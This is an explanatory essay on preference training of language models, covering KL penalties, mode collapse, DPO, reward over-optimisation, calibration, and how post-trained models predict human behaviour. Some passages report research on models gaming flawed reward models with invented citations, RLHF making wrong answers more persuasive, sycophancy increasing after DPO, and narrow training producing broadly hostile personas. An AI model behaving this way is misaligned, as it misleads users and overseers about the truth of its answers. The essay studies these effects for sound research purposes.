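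Other researchers explain the collapse differently. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes it to the direction of the KL divergence that training minimises, since "reverse" KL, which averages over the policy's own answers, tends to favour a single peak. GX-Chen and colleagues had argued the year before that this is true only of a model too simple to fit the target, and that a flexible model can fit it using either direction. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes collapse to the objective itself, which is to maximise an average score. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that the KL penalty prevents collapse, because every answer that starts with some probability keeps some. The proof is sound, but the remaining probability can be very small, as in the knuckle example with β = 0.25, where the myth keeps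 0.01 per cent.

In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for writing either "1" or "2" in the right format. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up writing only one number, usually "1", which the model had favoured from the start. Their theory predicts that the best policy would have kept the starting ratio, because both numbers earned the same reward. Unless that ratio was already extreme, training must have reduced variety further than the objective required.

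*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in a simple setting without a KL penalty, two standard algorithms almost surely settle on a single answer. This happens because an answer that the policy happens to give more often earns more reward, which makes the policy give it even more often.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the scores so that all good answers become equally likely. If B and C both count as good, their method uses B, the more common of the two, as an anchor and leaves its score at 0. With β = 1, it gives C a score of ln (0.6/0.3), or about 0.69, to make up for C's lower starting probability. The best policy then gives B and C 48.5% each and A 3%. But C's original score was 1, so the method has discarded the raters' preference for C over B. That seems right if the answers are two equally good poems, but less obviously so if raters had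 a reason to prefer one.

Whether diversity has fallen also depends on how it is measured. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small chat model on creative questions with two standard algorithms, the variety of its word sequences rose from 0.41 to about 0.50, but the variety of meaning fell from 0.22 to 0.19.

Entropy can mislead too. If the policy in the knuckle example drops the myth and keeps B and C in their old ratio, entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.64, even though the mix of correct answers hasn't changed. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) therefore recommends applying the KL penalty only to the distribution of correct answers. The ordinary penalty also protects variety, but *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that it somewhat reduces training accuracy and can limit how much a model that starts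 out weak improves.

### Is a reward evidence?

The formula for the best policy looks like Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis and then rescales. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, take the resemblance seriously. Their case goes roughly like this:

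1. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the answer with the highest score. Even if the scores captured people's preferences perfectly, we wouldn't want a language model that gave only that answer.
2. With the KL penalty, the best policy is the starting model's distribution multiplied by e^(r(y)/β) and rescaled. This has the form of a prior updated on evidence.
3. Raising the objective is the same as reducing the KL divergence between the policy and this updated distribution. Statisticians call that variational inference, a standard way of approximating a Bayesian answer.
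4. Fine-tuning therefore consists of deciding what the updated distribution should be and then approximating it. Each can go wrong without the other.
5. Reinforcement learning without divergence minimisation makes models degenerate, while divergence minimisation without reinforcement learning works well. So the divergence minimisation seems to explain the success of RLHF, and the reward maximisation does not.

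The fifth step is what they call a "double dissociation" argument, a form of reasoning from neuropsychology. Their example of divergence minimisation without reinforcement learning is Generative Distributional Control, which fits a model to a target distribution using the opposite direction of KL divergence from RLHF. They report that the two methods give comparable results.

This shows that developers can do without the reinforcement learning algorithm, but not that they can do without the reward. The target distribution still has to favour some texts over others, whether through scores or through a rule such as a ban on swearing. Without that preference, minimising the divergence from the SFT model would just give us the SFT model back. The success of RLHF depends on both the reward and the divergence term.

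A KL penalty does not guarantee the variety that Korbak and colleagues value, since a small β brings back most of the collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues use the same formula as Korbak and colleagues and agree that training fits a target distribution. The two groups disagree mainly because Korbak and colleagues emphasise that the penalty can preserve variety, while GX-Chen and colleagues look at the settings developers often use.

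In the Bayesian view, it is harder to say what the reward is evidence of. In the appendix, Korbak and colleagues define the evidence as the assumption that the model is optimal, with probability e^(r(y)) given answer y. For this to be a probability, no score can be above zero. Subtracting 1 from the knuckle scores gives −2, −1 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 0.14, 0.37 and 1. Applying Bayes' rule to the SFT shares then gives 2.5/41/56, as it should.

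This has a clear meaning when, for example, an answer's score is the logarithm of the probability that it is inoffensive. The updated distribution is then the starting model's distribution over answers, conditional on the answer being inoffensive. Preference scores have no such direct meaning, because raters never report whether an answer is "optimal". Suppose the evidence were that a rater preferred the policy's answer to a standard copy of B. The probability of that preference would be 27 per cent if the policy's answer were A, 50 per cent if it were B and 73 per cent if it were C. Bayes' rule would then give A, B and C probabilities of 5, 55 and 40 per cent, which is not the policy that training aims for.

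If a rival answer were so good that it nearly always won, the chance of an answer y beating it would be almost proportional to e^(r(y)). The best policy with β = 1 therefore resembles the SFT model's answers after we keep only those that beat this rival. With β = 0.25, each answer has to win four times in a row, and with β = 0.001, a thousand times.

On this reading, a reward can be evidence about which of the starting model's answers would pass an imaginary test. A 56 per cent share for C doesn't mean that the model is 56 per cent sure C is true, or that 56 per cent of people prefer it. Developers also choose how many times to count the evidence, a choice that someone updating their beliefs on a real observation doesn't have.

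The Bayesian description is still useful because it shows that the result depends on the starting model as well as the reward. It doesn't rule out calling the policy a reward maximiser. Korbak and colleagues accept that one can rewrite the objective as an average reward by subtracting β ln [π(y)/π₀(y)] from each score. This reward is odd because it depends on the policy's own probabilities. Korbak's 2024 thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, says more cautiously that one can "seemingly" rewrite the objective this way.

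Korbak and colleagues also mention a pattern that their account doesn't yet explain. During RLHF, the average reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The formula for the best policy partly explains this. For small changes, it implies that the gain in average score is about √(2 × V × KL), where V is the variance of the scores under the starting model. In the knuckle example with β = 1, V is 0.36 and the KL divergence is 0.163, so the predicted gain is 0.34, which matches the actual gain to two decimal places. But this explanation assumes that the policy is the best one for some β at every point in training, which real training doesn't guarantee.

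### Direct Preference Optimization

The same algebra is what allows DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) to do without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the equation that expresses the score in terms of the best policy. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so the awkward term β ln Z cancels and leaves

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(β ln [π(y₁) / π₀(y₁)] − β ln [π(y₂) / π₀(y₂)])

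DPO adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. In experiments on models with up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO worked at least as well as existing methods in sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue.

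The subtitle of their paper is *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. In the knuckle example with β = 1, the best policy multiplies C's starting share by 1.87 and B's by 0.69. The ratio of these factors is 2.72, whose natural logarithm is 1, so the policy implies that raters will choose C over B 73 per cent of the time, the same figure the reward model predicts.

But we can't recover this preference from the policy alone. The policy gives C 56 per cent of the time and B 41 per cent. If we treated those shares as preferences, we would wrongly conclude that raters choose C over B 58 per cent of the time. To get the right number, we also need β and the SFT model, because the preference is reflected in how the probabilities changed from the SFT model to the policy.

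It is also very easy for a policy to encode a reward in this sense. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a policy can represent any reward that the Bradley–Terry model can express, up to a constant for each prompt. Conversely, given a starting model and a β, every policy implies some reward. For example, supervised fine-tuning doubled B's share and tripled C's relative to the base model that matched the web text. With β = 1, the SFT model therefore implies that raters choose C over B 60 per cent of the time, even though no rater had compared anything at that stage.

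So a policy can encode a reward without being a model of preferences. A policy trained with DPO has a better claim to be one than a policy trained with supervised fine-tuning, because DPO fits the encoded reward to actual comparisons and we can test the result on new ones. The policy's changes in probability have to match what raters chose, and the same probabilities determine what the chatbot writes. In the shopping-list example, this would be like using one sheet of paper for both the detective's notes and the second shopper's list.

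### Why a separate reward model can still help

A separate reward model seems pointless if a policy can learn directly from comparisons. The reward model learns from the same comparisons, so it can't add any information about raters, and it may lose some. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under idealised conditions, training with or without a separate reward model produces the same policy. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of rewards.

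In practice, the longer route usually works better. Swamy and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using the same optimiser, starting model and human comparisons for both methods. The offline method applied DPO to the recorded comparisons. The online method had the policy write 25 new summaries for each prompt, used a reward model to rank them, and then applied DPO to the best and worst. GPT-4o chose the online method's summaries more often, and the gap stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points when they varied the number of human comparisons.

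More training data for the policy didn't seem to explain the online method's gains, because nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped. A wider range of comparisons for the reward model didn't seem to explain them either, because the method still produced gains when all the comparisons came from a single model.

They favour the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. They compare it to a maze, where you can recognise a good route by checking that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, but to find one you need to know which way to turn at every junction. A reward model can learn the simpler task from fewer comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are best according to some fairly simple reward, rather than all possible policies.

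If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, which require little planning, and the online method gained only about one percentage point. In another test, they scored summaries by their overlap with a reference text, and the online method gave no improvement. A judge would have to know the reference text to score summaries this way, and anyone who knew it could write it out.

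These are good tests because their results could have counted against the explanation. Still, they cover only one kind of task, and in the two-word test GPT-4o both supplied the training preferences and judged the results. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

They also found that an ordinary reward model predicted held-out choices better than the reward encoded in a DPO policy did. So although every policy is implicitly a reward model, it seems to be a worse one than a network trained only to judge responses. If we want a model of what raters prefer, the reward model is the better candidate, and the policy is a system that uses it.

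### When higher scores mean worse answers

All of this assumes the scores are right. Suppose the SFT model can also give a fourth answer, D, which cites an impressive study that doesn't exist. D starts with a share of 0.1 per cent, taken from C's. The reward model gives it 3 points, but raters with time to check would give it −2. The other scores are correct.

| | Share of D | Average score from the reward model | Average score from careful raters |
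|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 1.4% | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Best policy, β = 0.25 | 91% | 2.81 | −1.72 |

Mild optimisation improves the answers by both standards. Stronger optimisation exploits the reward model's mistake and makes D the usual answer, which is known as over-optimisation. The mistake hardly affects the reward model's accuracy on the SFT model's answers, because D is rare among them. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the answers on which the reward model is accurate, which is another reason to use it.

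Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton gave the standard demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. As the policies moved away from the starting model, the smaller reward models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Giving the smaller reward models more parameters and more training data reduced the problem.

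Rafailov and colleagues left open whether DPO has the same problem, and a 2024 follow-up led by Rafailov found that it does. Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent this, because the reward encoded in the policy can also be wrong about unusual answers. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, RLHF made wrong answers more convincing, which suggests that something similar happens when the judges are people with only a few minutes to decide.

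One proposed remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that such ensembles reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. An ensemble helps if only one of its models overrates the invented study, but not if all of them do.

Another option is to penalise large increases in the probability of rare answers more heavily. Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak for this, and add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squares of the ratios π(y)/π₀(y) over the starting model's answers and subtracts one. In the last row of the table, the chi-squared divergence is about 820, nearly all of it from D, while the KL divergence is only about 6 because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio. But such a penalty applies to a rare answer that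 really is better just as it does to an invented study, so it would also make the policy slower to adopt the better answer.

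## Whether preference-trained models still describe people

In the knuckle example, 60 per cent of the web text repeats the myth about arthritis, but the best policy with β = 1 repeats it only 2.5 per cent of the time. That is an improvement for someone with sore knuckles, but a large error for a sociologist who wants to know what people tell one another about knuckles.

Researchers use language models to stand in for people, for example to try out survey questions or predict the results of experiments. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) point out that nearly all of this work uses post-trained models, and ask whether base models would predict people better.

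### What people do and what they approve of

A descriptive account of behaviour covers what people do, while a normative one covers what they ought to do. A model trained on raters' approval may predict the behaviour they endorse, even when people behave differently.

The formula for the best policy implies that preference training should make predictions more accurate where people act as raters approve and less accurate where they don't. Suppose a base model predicts that players in some game will cooperate 60 per cent of the time, and cooperation scores one point higher than not cooperating because raters approve of it. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of cooperation by e, which raises the prediction to about 80 per cent. If people do cooperate 80 per cent of the time, the prediction is now right. But if they cooperate only 40 per cent of the time, because their opponents have just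 cheated them, the error has doubled from 20 points to 40.

This assumes that raters' preferences about chatbot answers carry over to the model's predictions about games, although probably few raters have ever compared two moves in a game.

### Repeated games

Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on 120 pairs of models from 23 families. Each pair has a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer. The models predicted 10,050 decisions people made in four kinds of repeated game.

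| Game | What the person decided | Decisions | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Whether to accept a split of a sum of money, which could lose value each round | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | Whether to buy from a seller who profits even if the product is bad | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price, reject it or deal with someone else | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
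| Matrix games | Which of two moves to make in the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Battle of the Sexes | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

For each decision, the model received the rules, the history of the game and a record that broke off just before the person's choice. The researchers then read off the probabilities of the possible next tokens, without having the model write an answer. If "accept" had a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, for example, they divided 0.54 by the total of 0.90 to get a predicted 0.60 chance of acceptance.

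In 213 of the 235 valid comparisons, the base model's predictions correlated more strongly with people's choices than the post-trained model's did.

Constant errors don't affect correlation. A model that overestimates every chance of acceptance by 20 points can have the same correlation as one that gets them all right, so a fixed bonus for cooperation, as in the example above, would hardly affect the score. The base models scored higher because they better predicted when people would accept or refuse. In bargaining, the base version of Llama-3-70B had a correlation of 0.35 with people's choices. The post-trained version's correlation was −0.36, so it tended to give acceptance a higher probability where people were less likely to accept.

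Shapira and colleagues applied two filters, which left far fewer valid comparisons than the possible 480. They dropped a pair of models from a game if either model gave the decision tokens less than 80 per cent of its probability on average, or if both models had correlations below 0.3. Without the filters, base models won by 380 to 100, so the filters affect the ratio but not the direction of the result. Most of the winners were weak predictors. Only four comparisons included a model that reached a correlation of 0.5, which would account for a quarter of the variation in people's choices.

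The prompt format could have favoured the base models, since each post-trained model received its prompt inside its developer's chat markers. Base models still won by 5.0 to 1 when both models received plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat markers, which the base models had never trained on.

A more interesting objection is that the post-trained models were working out how to play well instead of predicting what someone did. The researchers therefore reworded the prompt to ask the models to predict the participant's decision. Base models won 105 of 108 comparisons with this wording in bargaining and negotiation. Across ten wordings, including some that described the player as selfish or emotional, they won 959 of 1,003.

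The reported odds of getting the main result by chance, below one in 10⁴⁰, are harder to accept. That calculation treats every comparison as an independent coin toss, but 97 of the 235 involve Qwen models, and some post-trained models appear in two pairs. Still, base models won most of the comparisons in each of the seven largest model families, which would be surprising if the effect came from one developer's practices.

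### Where the post-trained models did better

In the first round of bargaining, before the players had any history, post-trained models won by 61 to 32. They were also slightly ahead in the first rounds of negotiation and persuasion, but those margins could easily be chance. From the second round on, base models won in all three games, by 82 to 4 in bargaining. Post-trained models seem to predict badly some of the ways people respond to earlier treatment, such as retaliating or losing trust.

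Post-trained models also predicted people's choices better than base models did in games that people play only once. The test used 2,416 such games and about 93,000 human decisions, and the post-trained model did better in 57 of 71 pairs. Game theorists predict play with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. People's choices in these games had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium. The average correlation was 0.41 for the post-trained models' predictions and 0.28 for the base models'.

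This fits the hypothesis, but the word "normative" is ambiguous. Shapira and colleagues describe post-training as favouring cooperative and fair behaviour, yet the equilibrium in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma is for both players to defect. A model that leaned towards what raters approve of and one that leaned towards the textbook solution would make opposite predictions there. Either could count as a normative bias, which makes the hypothesis harder to refute. The researchers also suggest a simpler explanation, that one-shot games are common in textbooks and post-training may reinforce textbook answers.

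The one-shot figures also need checking. In the paper's appendix, the correlations with human choices are close to zero for both models in every pair, and the highest is 0.16. None of those pairs should have passed a filter of 0.3, so either the listed correlations or the description of the filter must be wrong.

The last test used 1,001 choices between two lotteries, such as a 60 per cent chance of $10 (otherwise $2) against an 80 per cent chance of $7 (otherwise $1). Post-trained models matched people's choices better than their base models in 62 of 90 pairs, but the results varied between model families. Post-trained Yi-34B scored 0.82 against its base model's 0.48, while the base model did better in all five pairs of Qwen models with 32 to 72 billion parameters. Shapira and colleagues don't report how closely people followed any normative theory in these choices, so the test shows that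 the base models' advantage has limits but doesn't explain why.

These wins count against the idea that post-training simply damages a model, because a damaged model should do worse everywhere. But the design can't show that preferences caused the change. The post-trained models had typically been through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and either could have caused it. Also, nobody asked raters which moves they approved of. The people in the repeated games were playing against language models, though most didn't know it. All the models tested have public weights, so the leading commercial chatbots might behave differently.

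### Opinion surveys

Opinion surveys provide a different kind of evidence, because most of their questions have no correct answer. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave 1,498 questions from Pew Research surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probability each model assigned to each answer option with the share of Americans who chose it.

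They measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total of probability moved, multiplied by the distance it moves, needed to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that puts all its probability on "a fair amount" is one step off, and one that puts it all on "not at all" is three steps off. The KL divergence would treat the two errors as equally bad.

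OpenAI's models trained on human feedback matched the public's answers less closely than its base models did. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the base model davinci scored 0.79 against the answers of political moderates, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning, scored 0.71. The trained model typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on one option. That option was often the most popular one among liberals and moderates, so the model could correctly predict what most Democrats think of a president while giving almost no probability to the views of Democrats who disagree.

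The tuned model from AI21 Labs hardly differed from the company's base models. It scored 0.80 for similarity to moderates, compared with 0.81 for a base model of the same size. Training on feedback therefore doesn't always have this effect, or at least not to the same degree. The comparison is imperfect because the companies didn't fully describe their models, and Santurkar and colleagues warn that some models treated as base models may also have had instruction tuning.

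Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, tested Llama-2-7B and its chat version, a pair with a clearer history. They told each model which group a respondent belonged to and measured how far the model's answers were from that group's real answers. The first column of results covers Pew questions, and the second covers the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

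| Source of the predictions | Pew | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.308 | 0.383 |
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Base model | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Chat model after training on surveys | 0.109 | 0.148 |
| Base model after training on surveys | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| A fresh sample of the same people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The chat model did far worse than the base model, but the base model was barely better than giving every option the same probability. It beat the chat model mainly because it spread its probability across the options. The chat model tended to put most of its probability on one option, such as "A", and this measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Larger base models did somewhat better, and Llama-3-70B reached 0.138 on the Pew questions.

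Post-training hurts only some predictions about people. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well language models simulate human behaviour, sorted questions by how much people disagreed and compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning helped when most people gave the same answer. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, where 0 means everyone agrees and 1 means the options are equally popular. On a question with two options, that is a split of about 76 to 24. The 60/30/10 split in the knuckle example has a normalised entropy of 0.82, so we expect a tuned model to predict it no better than its base model.

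This is easier to explain by how concentrated the model's probabilities are than by what raters approve of. A tuned model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will do well when nearly everyone gives that answer, whether or not raters would endorse it.

### Training a model on what people choose

Suh and colleagues also trained models directly on survey results, using 22 groups' answers to 3,229 questions. They minimised the KL divergence from each group's answers to the model's. This applies the pretraining objective to a population's answers instead of its writing. The training closed about 47 per cent of the gap between the base model and a fresh sample of people, and worked nearly as well for groups absent from the training data, such as people aged 18 to 29.

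A fairly light round of further training made the chat model usable again and brought it almost level with the base model on the Pew questions, at 0.109 against 0.106. Post-training had evidently not erased what the model needed to predict opinions. It may have done some lasting damage, though, because the chat model stayed further behind on the General Social Survey.

Much depends on the objective. When the researchers trained the base model only on each group's most popular answer, its distance on the Pew questions was 0.163, not much better than before training. This training used the same questions and respondents but left out the minority answers.

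Binz and colleagues used the same general approach for Centaur, a set of Llama models fine-tuned on a large collection of psychology experiments. *SimBench* contrasts this specialised training with ordinary instruction tuning. So fine-tuning doesn't in itself make a model less descriptive of people. A model fine-tuned on what people chose for themselves is trained to predict those choices, while a model trained on raters' verdicts about chatbot answers is not.

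### Separating the stages

To find out whether supervised fine-tuning or preference training causes the damage, researchers need the versions of a model in between, and most developers release only the first and last. Even a full set would leave some doubt. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, so researchers can't separate a stage's own effect from an inherited one by studying a single sequence. Its experiments compare five routes: supervised fine-tuning alone, and supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, by a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO, or by both in either order.

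The Allen Institute for AI releases intermediate versions of its OLMo models, and studies of these versions don't consistently trace the loss of variety to one training stage. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how much each stage narrowed the range of stories that OLMo-2 models would write. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning reduced the range by 42.3 per cent and DPO by 20.5 per cent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the figures were 14.9 and 25.6 per cent.

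Evidence suggests that preference training increases sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that OLMo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage and stayed high afterwards. Yet much of the data for that stage contained no human preferences. In 125,000 of the pairs, the "preferred" answer came from a large model and the "rejected" one from a small model, and a GPT model judged another 125,000. Training on comparisons can therefore change how a model treats people even if no rater asked for the change.

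*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) said it was unclear how each post-training stage affects the match between models and people, and examined this in OLMo and two other model families. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses 13 versions of Olmo 3, including some that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Neither study measured how well the models predict people. Base OLMo models won 16 of 19 comparisons in the repeated games, so running those games on the intermediate versions would be a good way to find out at which stage the advantage disappears.

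### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70 per cent, about 70 per cent should be correct.

A pure predictor should be calibrated, since the pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation actually occurs. But calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A model that assigns 25 per cent to every option on a four-choice test is perfectly calibrated, even though its probabilities don't help anyone choose an answer.

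The base model's 60 per cent for the knuckle myth is a calibrated forecast of web text but a terrible estimate of the chance that the myth is true. Researchers usually test calibration on exam questions, where these two probabilities are closer because the text after a question usually gives the right answer.

Reinforcement learning removes the reason for a model to be calibrated. Suppose a model can't tell 100 two-option questions apart. It assigns the first option a probability of 70 per cent on each, and the first option is right on 70 of them. If the model is then rewarded with one point for each correct answer, the first option earns 0.4 points more on average than the second. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the first option's odds by e⁴, which raises its probability to 99.2 per cent, although it is still right only 70 per cent of the time.

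Measurements mostly support this. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes pretrained models as generally well calibrated and cites four studies in which post-training made their calibration significantly worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves. As in the games, most of these comparisons measure the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

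Part of the overconfidence comes from the conversational format. Instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when it presents the same answer as the user's. A model that only predicted whether the answer was right would be equally confident in both cases, unless one source was more reliable.

A chatbot can also state its confidence in words, and what it states may not match its token probabilities. According to *Position* (2026), these statements are often overconfident too, and reinforcement learning can make them worse.

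Developers can correct some of this afterwards with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes the method as widely used and often more effective than related changes to training. In the example above, dividing by 5.7 would turn 99.2 per cent back into 70. But when there are only two possible moves, using the same constant throughout doesn't change how the model ranks decisions by their likelihood of acceptance. It could make the post-trained Llama-3-70B less confident in the bargaining game without teaching it when people refuse.

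Another solution is to reward calibration during reinforcement learning. Suppose a model states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, and loses the squared difference between that number and the result, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time loses 0.30 on average if it always claims certainty, but only 0.21 if it always states 0.7. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models with rewards for correct answers and for calibrated confidence, which the models state both before and after they reason.

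That would make a chatbot more trustworthy about its own answers, but not necessarily about what people believe. A model could state 99 per cent confidence that knuckle cracking doesn't cause arthritis, be well calibrated on such questions, and still badly underestimate how many people believe it does.

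## Rival accounts of what a fine-tuned model is

A chatbot's answers alone don't reveal what it is a model of. Researchers and philosophers have described fine-tuned models in four main ways: as models of text, as predictors of a single character, as systems whose internal states track the world, and as agents or tools that produce whatever earns approval.

Suppose a chatbot answers the knuckle question with C, the fuller correct answer, but its internal activity still contains a pattern that made the base model write A, the myth. If researchers strengthen that pattern, the chatbot writes A instead. Each view implies a different explanation for why the chatbot's internal states favour an answer it doesn't give.

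### A model of text, slightly skewed

Murray Shanahan argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that fine-tuning changes little about what a language model is. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A base model models the distribution of tokens in a vast body of human writing. To ask it a question is really to ask which words are likely to come next.
2. What counts most about a model is the finished product, more than the process that made it.
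3. Preference training has the same result as ordinary training on a larger body of text, to which raters and users have added enough examples to outnumber the ones they dislike.
4. A fine-tuned model is therefore still a model of the distribution of tokens in human language, though a "slightly skewed" one. To ask it a question is to ask which words that users and raters would most approve of are most likely to come next.

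Shanahan's example is an imaginary politician called Boris Frump, whom half the public reveres and half despises. A base model might be equally likely to complete "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment or an insult. If raters favour neutral answers, the fine-tuned model will write something like "a well-known politician".

The third premise is true, but it proves less than it seems to. The best policy for β = 1 gives the myth 2.5 per cent of the time. To turn the web's 60/30/10 split into that policy, raters would have to add about 2,300 answers for every 100 on the web, none containing the myth. The best policy for β = 0.25 starts from the same SFT model and gives the myth only about 0.01 per cent of the time, so matching it would take more than half a million added answers for every 100. Additions of this size would heavily skew the answers to this question, even if they are small compared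 with everything people write.

The larger problem is that any distribution of answers would match some imaginary body of text. A program that always replied "banana" would perfectly model a corpus that contained only that word. So finding that a fine-tuned model matches some imaginary text doesn't show that the model still has human writing as its target.

One could reply that the match is far from arbitrary, because most of a chatbot's probabilities still come from real writing. Shanahan also considers the reverse case, in which preference training starts from random tokens and, given an astronomical number of raters and geological amounts of time, could end with something comparable to an ordinary language model. Two networks that give the same probabilities are models of the same distribution in the statistical sense, however they came about. But their histories matter in the functional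 sense, which is why Millière and Buckner treat the new functions from fine-tuning as evidence against descriptions of this kind.

On the text view, the state that favours A in our example reflects how often people write the myth, while C is both fairly likely and approved. Shanahan holds that a language model by itself has no notion of truth and stores knowledge only as an encyclopedia does, so on this view the chatbot isn't lying. When the model continues a forum post outside a conversation, we would expect it to repeat the myth about as often as people on the web do. If it avoided the myth there too, the skew would have spread well beyond the answers that raters scored.

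### A predictor narrowed to one character

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, treat fine-tuning as a form of conditioning, which narrows a predictor to some of the texts it could have continued. A prompt does this too, since a network given the opening of a medical leaflet will predict what medical leaflets contain. The RLHF conditioning hypothesis is that preference training works in the same way. Hubinger and colleagues count reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as a method of conditioning, but they are unsure that prediction is the best framework for RLHF.

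Shanahan and colleagues proposed a related account in 2023, in which a chatbot plays a role and its apparent beliefs belong to the role. A fuller statement comes from three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*. They claim no originality for the idea, which goes back to writers such as Andreas and janus, but they set it out in detail:

1. To predict stories, speeches and forum threads, a network learns during pretraining to write as many different characters.
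2. In a chat, it predicts the words of one character, the Assistant.
3. Each answer in the training data is evidence about the Assistant. Training on it makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer.
4. It is easier for training to reuse characters from pretraining than to build new goals from scratch.
5. A chatbot's behaviour therefore depends largely on the Assistant's traits, which post-training has refined.

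The third premise goes further than the Bayesian reading of RLHF because its hypotheses are about the writer rather than about answers to one prompt, so approval of C can change answers to other questions. Suppose the base model starts with a 20 per cent probability that the writer works for a health reference site and an 80 per cent probability that they post on forums. In the earlier example, reference sites gave answer C 30 per cent of the time and forums gave it 5 per cent of the time. One training example with C raises the probability of the reference site to 60 per cent, and a second raises it to 90 per cent. The network should then also assign a higher probability to better answers about whether carrots improve eyesight.

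Two examples lower the myth's probability from 60 to 25 per cent, but further examples can't lower it below 20 per cent, the rate at which reference sites repeat the myth. To reach 2.5 per cent by conditioning alone, the network would need to have learned about a rarer kind of writer who hardly ever repeats the myth.

Conditioning also can't select directly for truth. Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model to a system that predicts the images from a security camera. Its users can ask what is likely to follow an image of a diamond in a vault, but that image may come from a screen that a thief has put in front of the camera. Preference training likewise narrows a predictor to answers that raters approve of, and those answers may be false.

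The best behavioural evidence for the character view is that narrow training can have broad effects. Marks and colleagues cite Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then expressed a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Wichers and colleagues (2025) and Tan and colleagues (2025) studied a way to prevent this, which is to ask explicitly for insecure code in the training prompts. Training on the same code then no longer makes the model broadly hostile. The character view implies this result, because someone who writes insecure code on request may just be following instructions, while someone who slips it in unasked is probably careless or malicious.

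Evidence from inside networks supports the same view. Wang et al. (2025), a different team from the NVIDIA one mentioned earlier, examined versions of GPT-4o that had become hostile after narrow training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features, and found a feature they called "toxic persona". Hostile behaviour became more common when they strengthened this feature and rarer when they weakened it. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

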